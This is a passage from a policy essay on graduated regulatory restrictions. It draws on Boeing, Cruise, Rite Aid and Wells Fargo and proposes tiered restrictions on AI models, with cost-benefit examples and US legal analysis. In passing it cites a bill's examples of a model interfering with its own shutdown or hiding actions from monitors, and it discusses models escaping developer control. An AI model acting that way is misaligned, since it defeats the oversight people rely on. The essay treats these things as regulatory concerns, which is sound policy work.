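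Boeing had 90 days to produce a plan. The plan, as the FAA (2024) described it on 30 May, covered training, simpler work instructions, closer control of suppliers, more internal audits and better ways for employees to report safety problems. FAA leaders would meet the company weekly and review its progress monthly. The condition for raising the limit was vaguer. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the agency would approve no increase "until we're satisfied" (Whitaker, in *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*). In July 2025 his successor, Bryan Bedford, said he wanted to see long-term trends, a healthy workforce and a healthy safety culture, according to Pakistan Today's *US aviation regulators to assess Boeing's supply chain* (2025).

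The FAA raised the limit in small steps:

| Date | Planes per month | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | Door-plug failure |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA reviews of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | A further FAA review, after Boeing had tested its system at the new rate |

Yamat and Funk (2025) reported the October increase. AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next MAX production increase, CEO Ortberg says* describes the test before the May increase. In July Boeing was already studying further increases, according to Catchpole and Shepardson's *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). The FAA has also kept control over where the company builds. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported in November that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver 737s from a new assembly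 line in Everett, Washington.

### When the limit made a difference

The limit of 38 aircraft a month did not constrain Boeing's production for more than a year. Investigations and a strike that stopped factories for almost eight weeks kept production well below that level in 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. By September 2026, a wing shortage was slowing its attempt to stabilize production at 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The limit therefore seems to have had its strongest direct effect for a few months in 2025.

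Limiting production for even a few months can be expensive. Suppose that Boeing could have built 42 planes a month instead of 38 for four months, and that each sale was worth $50 million. The limit would have held back 16 planes and $800 million of revenue, although much of that revenue would only have been delayed, since airlines still wanted the planes. The FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door-plug failure. Unlike the fine, the limit would also have imposed costs on airlines waiting for new aircraft.

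In 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that production defects in the 737 MAX had fallen by 30% since the previous year (American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate*). The FAA's production limit may have helped, since managers knew they could not speed up until quality improved. It cannot have helped by slowing the factory, which was mostly running below the limit anyway. But the figure comes from Boeing, and the FAA had also sent more inspectors and was checking every finished 737 MAX itself.

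### Alternate weeks

Boeing was also under an older restriction, and the way it ended produced better evidence. Each new plane must be certified as safe before an airline can fly it, and the FAA normally lets a unit inside Boeing do this on its behalf. The FAA took the job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some of these planes, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA compared its findings with Boeing's. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

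This was a controlled comparison because both sides inspected planes from the same factories over the same months, so a general improvement in quality could not make Boeing's inspectors look better than the government's. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and could have been unusually careful while the comparison lasted. A regulator could run a similar test on an AI developer that had lost the right to approve its own safety evaluations, by having outside evaluators test every second model update.

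The two Boeing restrictions addressed different failures. The production limit capped how much the company could make, while the loss of authority to certify its own planes meant the government relied less on the company's assurances. The second kind of restriction would better suit an AI developer that had misled a regulator about its safeguards, and it would take nothing away from users.

### Cruise's two restrictions

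Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 17 August 2023, one of them collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed. The original permit was for 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

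If every car is equally likely to crash, halving a fleet halves the expected number of crashes but doesn't make any single car safer. On 2 October, while the smaller fleet was still operating, a Cruise car was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian. The DMV concluded that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

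Halving the fleet only reduced the number of cars on the road, while the DMV came to believe that the problem was with the cars themselves and the company. Still, one serious collision doesn't prove that the first restriction was a mistake. There might have been more collisions with twice as many cars on the road, and nobody in August could have known that the company would later be less than candid.

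The suspension was partial, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It was both a sanction and a precaution. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds. Three concern danger to the public, and the fourth is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back but left them out of the public statement, so other robotaxi companies could not learn from it what Cruise had to prove.

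Cruise never restored its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed by stopping the company's main activity for more than a year, but Cruise was already losing large sums and might have closed anyway. A partial restriction can thus end a product even when the regulator has left the company a way to resume, as happened for a time with the bowel drug alosetron.

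### California's rules for smaller steps

In April 2026, California gave its DMV explicit powers to restrict a self-driving car company without suspending its permit. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). The final text of the regulations calls these "incremental enforcement measures". They are the closest existing model for graduated restriction of an AI product, because they restrict the deployment of a machine that makes its own decisions.

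| Limit in California's rules | Similar limit on an AI model |
|---|---|
| Fewer vehicles in an area | Fewer agents running at once |
| A smaller area, or only certain roads or weather | Fewer countries or permitted uses |
| Shorter operating hours | Agents run only while the developer's safety staff are on duty |
| A test driver or support worker in the vehicle | A person approves each risky action before the agent takes it |

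The DMV can impose a limit for breaches, such as giving misleading information or ignoring a request for information, and for danger without any breach. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once for certain reasons, including an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must provide for one within 21 days of the request. The limit stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer works for the DMV, so the process is less independent than a court hearing.

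Since 1 July, police officers in California have also been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An AI regulator has no equivalent of a police officer who can spot problems on the road, because misuse of a model usually happens in private.

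To have a limit lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the limit once it is satisfied. This protects companies from endless restrictions, but it makes the limits weak as punishment. Because the rules set no minimum period, a company that had concealed a crash could correct its report, change its procedures and regain its full fleet within weeks. Deterrence would therefore depend on other penalties.

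One clause may also undermine partial restrictions. After a suspension, revocation or restriction, the manufacturer must "cease all further deployments of affected autonomous vehicles" until the DMV has verified the manufacturer's account of the repairs. If a company has to halve a fleet of 300 identical cars, the clause could mean that 150 must stop or that all 300 must. The wording is unclear, but the DMV presumably intends the first reading, since the second would turn every restriction into a suspension.

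As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have announced any restriction under the new rules. The rules show that a regulator can define such powers in detail, but not yet that it will use them or that companies will respond.

### Rite Aid and facial recognition

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid lost the right to use one kind of AI for one purpose. From 2012 to 2020 it ran facial recognition cameras in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. It alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also alleged that Rite Aid had used poor-quality photographs and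 had not properly tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The stores stayed open, and customers lost nothing they wanted. The restriction fit the breach unusually well because Rite Aid only used the technology and did not sell it. Few restrictions on a developer whose whole business is a general-purpose model would do so little harm to others.

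The ban worked as a punishment for past conduct, because it had a fixed term that Rite Aid could not shorten by improving. The conditions for using a similar system afterwards worked as a precaution. The company would need a program to test for errors and would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

The order did not end the practice, because Rite Aid, which disputed the allegations, had stopped using the cameras in 2020, more than three years earlier. We also don't know whether the company would have behaved better after the ban, because it closed its last stores in October 2025. The order may have deterred other retailers, but this is difficult to measure because retailers rarely announce decisions not to buy cameras.

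### Did the restrictions change conduct?

| | Wells Fargo | Boeing | Cruise | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer abuses and weak risk management | Door-plug failure and poor quality control | Fire-engine collision; then an injured pedestrian and incomplete disclosure | False matches and poor safeguards |
| Restriction | No growth in total assets | No increase in 737 MAX production | Half the fleet; then no driverless cars | No facial recognition for security |
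| Exit condition | Accepted plans, put into practice and reviewed by outsiders | FAA satisfied with quality | DMV satisfied that Cruise had met its requirements | None; fixed term |
| Duration | 7 years 4 months | 21 months at 38 a month, then eased in steps | About two months; then until the business closed | Five years, cut short when the stores closed |
| Change in conduct | Regulator found large improvements | Fewer defects, by the company's count | Another serious collision after the first limit; no return to service after the second | Had stopped before the order |

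The restrictions had some clear direct effects. Cruise's driverless taxis left the roads because the DMV suspended the permits, and Boeing built no more than 38 737 MAX planes a month in the summer of 2025 because the FAA would not allow more. Improvements in management are harder to attribute to the restrictions. At both Wells Fargo and Boeing, new leaders, extra inspections and the restriction all arrived within a few years of each other, and no similar company received the supervision without the limit. Evaluators of REMS have the same difficulty when a warning and a restriction start together.

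The cases support one assumption behind graduated sanctions, that officials will use a partial restriction against a company too important to close. Closing Wells Fargo or stopping all 737 production would have hurt millions of people, and neither regulator attempted it. The FAA imposed its limit 19 days after the door plug failed, while the Federal Reserve acted about 17 months after the first orders over the bank's sales practices. But these are well-known cases. To learn how often regulators act, a researcher would also need to count the serious breaches after which they did nothing.

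It is unknown whether the restrictions deterred other companies. Other banks may have become more careful after watching Wells Fargo lose money for seven years, but the supervisors and news coverage they shared with it could also explain any change. Testing for deterrence would require a measure of misconduct that does not rise just because regulators are looking harder.

All three regulators that imposed continuing limits on a company's main business had other powers over it that an AI regulator may lack. Wells Fargo consented to the cap and gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, and the Federal Reserve could follow the bank's size in its quarterly reports. The FAA certifies production lines, and a factory cannot hide aircraft built beyond the limit of 38 a month. Cruise needed a state permit to drive at all. The restrictions that worked most directly relied on a permission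 the company already needed and limited something the regulator could already observe. An American AI developer needs no permission to offer a model, and nobody outside the company can easily count how many agents it runs.

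## How should the steps, triggers and end of a restriction be set?

A regulator can settle most of the terms of a restriction before any developer breaks a rule. If it publishes each step in advance, with its trigger, evidence, time limit and exit condition, developers can see what conduct to avoid, and officials don't have to work out an order within a day, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

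### Five steps from monitoring to suspension

The sequence in the table combines the evidence from medicines, banks, aircraft, self-driving cars and AI models. No government has adopted it, and nobody has tested its time limits.

| Step | Risk that triggers it | Fault that triggers it | Evidence | Time limit | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A near miss or an unclear test result | A late or incomplete report | The developer's records or a credible outside report | 3 months | An audit finds the records complete |
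| Usage cap | Harm that takes many requests, such as mass fraud | Repeated carelessness | Logs of large-scale misuse | 3 months | The developer detects misuse that the regulator stages |
| Verified access | An ability that could cause severe harm but has many legitimate uses | Failure to run a promised safeguard | Tests in which ordinary accounts obtain the ability | 6 months | The safeguard passes new tests, and an auditor confirms that it runs all the time |
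| Capability limit | An ability too dangerous for most verified users | Concealing a failed safeguard | Independent tests of the ability | 6 months | A narrower safeguard passes the same tests |
| Suspension | Mass casualties or loss of control that no milder step would prevent | Defying an earlier order | Evidence that a court can review within days | 72 hours, then a month at a time if a court agrees | A milder step passes the tests and replaces the suspension |

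The risk should determine which part of the deployment to limit, because a cap on requests is useless if a single answer could do the damage. The fault should determine how long the restriction lasts and whether it also covers the developer's next model. A precautionary restriction would end as soon as the developer met the exit condition. Otherwise, it would expire at the end of a set period unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence. A sanction would run for its full term even if the developer repaired the fault early, unlike a restriction under California's rules for self-driving cars.

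The regulator would have to prove the breach at a hearing before imposing any sanction stricter than closer monitoring. It could do that only if the law had already placed a duty on the developer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models. A breach that put nobody at risk should lead only to monitoring or a fine. If the danger comes from internal experiments, each step should also apply to the developer's own staff and agents.

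### Triggers that officials can test

American proposals are mostly vague about triggers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, November 2026) announced a plan for emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". California's recommendations, published the same week, included a power of immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the summaries of both plans do not specify what evidence would justify an order.

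The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, is more specific. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) gives nearly the same figures for the bill Anthropic circulated. Such thresholds keep officials from acting over trivial harms, but someone still has to predict whether a model will cause that much harm.

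A trigger based on a test result is easier to verify than one based on a prediction. For instance, the regulator could require verified access if ordinary accounts got a model to write a working attack on up-to-date software in more than 1% of attempts. The regulator would have to keep some of the tasks secret, so that a developer could not train its model to refuse only the test tasks.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to a graduated scheme. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security must consider requiring developers to be able to throttle a model, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down. Developers might also have to be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would match the severity and immediacy of a credible risk.

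The bill's emergency power has a narrower trigger, because the department could issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". Examples include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A test showing that the public could use a model to build a weapon would probably not be enough. It is also unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would count, because the bill excludes structured testing and the attack began during a test. The bill sets no condition for ending an order, and it mentions the developer's culpability only as a factor in setting fines.

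### Choosing a step by its costs and benefits

The regulator must also choose between steps that would each reduce the danger. In the invented example below, all figures are for one month, and expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability.

| Restriction | Harm averted | Cost to users | Net benefit if expected harm is $400m | Net benefit if it is $4bn | Net benefit if it is $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
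| Verified access | 70% | $60m | $220m | $2.74bn | $13.94bn |
| Capability switched off | 85% | $150m | $190m | $3.25bn | $16.85bn |
| Suspension | 95% | $2bn | –$1.62bn | $1.8bn | $17bn |

Verified access is best when the expected harm is $400 million, and switching off the capability is best when it is $4 billion. The threshold between them is $600 million, because switching off the capability averts another 15% of the harm for another $90 million, which is 15% of $600 million. Suspension averts a further 10% for a further $1.85 billion, so it is best only above $18.5 billion. If the expected harm is below about $86 million, none of the three is worth its cost.

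The *FRONTIER Act* has a cruder test, which treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model in the example is worth $2 billion a month to its users and the expected harm is $1 billion. The model would pass, yet switching off the capability would still leave the public $700 million better off. A regulator should therefore compare the available restrictions with each other, as well as asking whether the model does more good than harm.

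The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the expected harm, which it rarely will. Suppose a reported danger would cause $4 billion of harm a month if it is real and none if it is a false alarm. Switching off the capability would be worth the cost if the chance that the danger was real were more than about 4%, while suspending the model would require a chance of more than 53%. Officials can therefore impose a cheap restriction based on weak evidence, but they need much better evidence to suspend a model.

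Users may also move to another model. If a tenth of the harm that each restriction prevents happens through other models instead, suspension becomes the best choice at about $20.6 billion rather than $18.5 billion. In the $400 million case, verified access stops being worthwhile if more than 79% of the harm it prevents moves to other models. Suspension may drive more users to other models than the milder steps would, because it gives every customer a reason to leave.

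The sum also treats a billion dollars of lost service and a billion dollars of damage as equal. Users can usually recover from a month without a model, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall a stolen copy of a model. Irreversible harm deserves extra weight because the regulator loses the chance to correct its mistake. No formula can determine how much, so officials should state the weight they used and let a court or legislature question it.

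Finally, the example concerns danger, not punishment, so a fine for any breach would come on top.

### When to skip steps

The regulator should skip any step that cannot contain the danger, and should begin with a severe step if waiting could allow irreversible harm. If a developer is about to publish the parameters of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the regulator has to act before the release, since no later restriction would work. The regulator also has a reason to skip steps if a developer falsifies its test results, because the milder steps depend on the developer's records.

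Starting with a severe restriction can make sense even when the worst outcome is unlikely. Suppose the regulator in the example sees a 90% chance that the expected harm is $1 billion a month and a 10% chance that it is $200 billion. The average is $20.9 billion, enough to justify suspension, although the more likely figure would justify only switching off the capability. A week's suspension would cost users about $500 million. If tests that week pointed to the lower figure, the regulator could switch to the capability limit and spare users most of the $2 billion cost of a full month's suspension.

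Some people think partial measures, however quickly imposed, are inadequate for catastrophic risks. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on legislation from September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The example illustrates the case for such a ban. Even suspension leaves 5% of the harm, because thieves could steal the model and the developer could still use it internally. If the expected harm were $1 trillion a month, $50 billion a month would remain.

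Limits on deployment also come too late for a model stolen during training, so *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) and *Certified Safe* propose rules for training as well as release.

These objections are convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, since checking customers' identities does not restrain the model itself. Such a model would need limits on training and internal use, and perhaps should not be built. The objections are weaker against partial restrictions on lesser dangers, such as a model that helps criminals find software flaws. A legislature could ban the most dangerous systems and use graduated restrictions for the rest, but it would need a clear test for when a model is dangerous enough to ban.

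### Legal limits in the United States

An American regulator would need a law that clearly gave it these powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency has the authority to restrict access to frontier models in general. Since a 2024 ruling, courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A statute that listed verified access, capability limits and the other steps would be legally safer than one that told an agency to keep AI safe.

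The usual process for making rules is also slow. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with a month or two of public comment in between. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. That would let a regulator update its tests as models improved, but outside experts would lose a chance to point out bad tests. Congress could instead let the regulator use a new test immediately and take comments while it was in force. The test would expire after six months unless the regulator had answered the comments.

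The First Amendment, which protects free speech, makes courts suspicious of prior restraint, meaning government action that prevents expression in advance. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI models or their outputs count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, and probably the algorithms used in training, but not the model's parameters. They think a licensing system would be lawful if it had:

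- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- access to the courts;
- a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no published standard. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* cites critics who called the order a prior restraint "justified by speculative risk".

Courts apply a stricter test to rules that depend on the subject of the speech. The government must show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while a rule that ignores content only has to be substantially related to an important one. A cap on the number of agents would therefore probably be easier to defend than a filter on questions about virology, even though the filter would not affect most users. This gives the regulator an unfortunate reason to choose the less targeted limit. The regulator would need good evidence of the danger and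 a low rate of false alarms to defend the filter. Mark and Scher think that preventing biological weapons could satisfy the stricter test. They point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

The government's case for a restriction could also be weaker if people can get the same ability elsewhere. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A court might see little point in restricting an ability that anyone could get from an open-weight model.

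Due process requires the government to give notice, a hearing and an impartial decision before it takes away something valuable. Georgia used to suspend uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without first considering whether they were at fault, unless they put up money to cover possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that drivers were entitled to a hearing before the suspension. A developer could likewise argue that it is entitled to a hearing before it is sanctioned.

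If the danger is imminent, a regulator could probably impose a restriction as a precaution and hear the developer soon afterwards, since the Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food before any hearing. The Court has also let states suspend the licenses of drivers who refuse an alcohol test. Similarly, a regulator might be able to restrict a developer quickly for refusing to let inspectors test its model.

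The government must also have a rational reason for treating similar companies differently. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Court let her claim proceed. Mark and Scher doubt that an AI developer would often win such a case, because the government needs only a rational basis. A regulator can still protect itself by recording why it restricted one model but not another with the same abilities. If the restriction is a sanction, proof of the breach would usually be a sufficient reason.

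### Agency orders, court orders and deadlines

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge in Washington decide whether to block a model, according to The News International. A judge is less likely than an official to punish a company for political reasons, but hearing a technical case takes time. Suppose the court needs two weeks and the expected harm is $4 billion a month. Waiting for permission to switch off the capability would allow about $1.6 billion of avoidable harm. Switching it off by mistake for two weeks would cost users about $70 million, while suspending the model by mistake for that long would cost more than $900 million. The agency should therefore be able to impose the milder steps itself, but should have to go to court quickly to keep a model suspended.

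Under the Kill Switch bill, the department could act alone. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But a mistaken shutdown could last for months, because the order would stay in force while the department reconsidered it, the order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no deadline for the court.

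ARI proposes emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. Such orders fit the First Amendment conditions better because the government has to start the case and justify the restriction. Officials also have to decide quickly whether their evidence is good enough. But a busy agency might let a necessary order lapse. A regulator could reduce this risk by preparing standard court papers in advance, and by using a milder step with a longer deadline whenever that would contain the danger.

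The penalty for disobeying an order also has to exceed the cost of obeying it. Roll Call reports that the Kill Switch bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. At the maximum rate, the fine would reach $400 million after 20 days, which equals the developer's cost of a restriction in the earlier worked example. The total would not be capped, unlike the fines for breaking a REMS.

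A deadline for the regulator needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer release its model if the evaluator is late, makes the check depend on the evaluator's staffing. Similarly, *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. But if a restriction always stays in force until the regulator acts, a slow regulator can turn a short sanction into a long one.

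A compromise would give the regulator 30 days to judge a developer's evidence that it had met the exit condition. If the regulator missed the deadline, the restriction would ease by one step, for example from a capability limit to verified access. The developer would benefit from the regulator's delay, but the public would keep some protection.

### Measuring the effect from the start

Every order should specify a baseline, a comparison and a review date, since evaluators of many REMS lacked the first two. Suppose the regulator restricts a model's hacking ability to verified users. Before the order takes effect, the regulator sends 200 test requests from ordinary accounts, and the model completes 40. When the regulator repeats the test three months later, the model completes six. Over the same period, the number for a similar unrestricted model falls from 40 to 30, perhaps because its developer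 improved its safeguards voluntarily. The restricted model's total fell by 34 and the unrestricted model's by 10, so the order probably explains about 24 of the 34.

In an emergency, the regulator may have no time to measure a baseline before issuing an order. The Kill Switch bill would partly solve this by requiring a developer under an order to preserve the model's parameters and usage records. If the developer also kept the old safeguard settings, testers could later measure what the model would have done without the order.

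Restoring the ability first to a random tenth of ordinary accounts could provide another comparison, but this would be too risky if a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Attackers could also distort the results by opening many accounts.

The first review should come within three months, because open-weight models may match a restricted ability a few months after a closed model first offers it. The reviewers should look at attempted misuse, wrongly blocked requests, applicants who failed to get verified access, and users who moved to other models. The order should state which results would tighten, loosen or end the restriction, so that neither side can change the criteria after seeing the results.

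A restriction imposed as a precaution protects against little once an open-weight model offers the same ability, so it should normally end. The *FRONTIER Act* might not lead to that result, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find elsewhere only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. Once open models have caught up, a fine could also replace a restriction imposed as a sanction.
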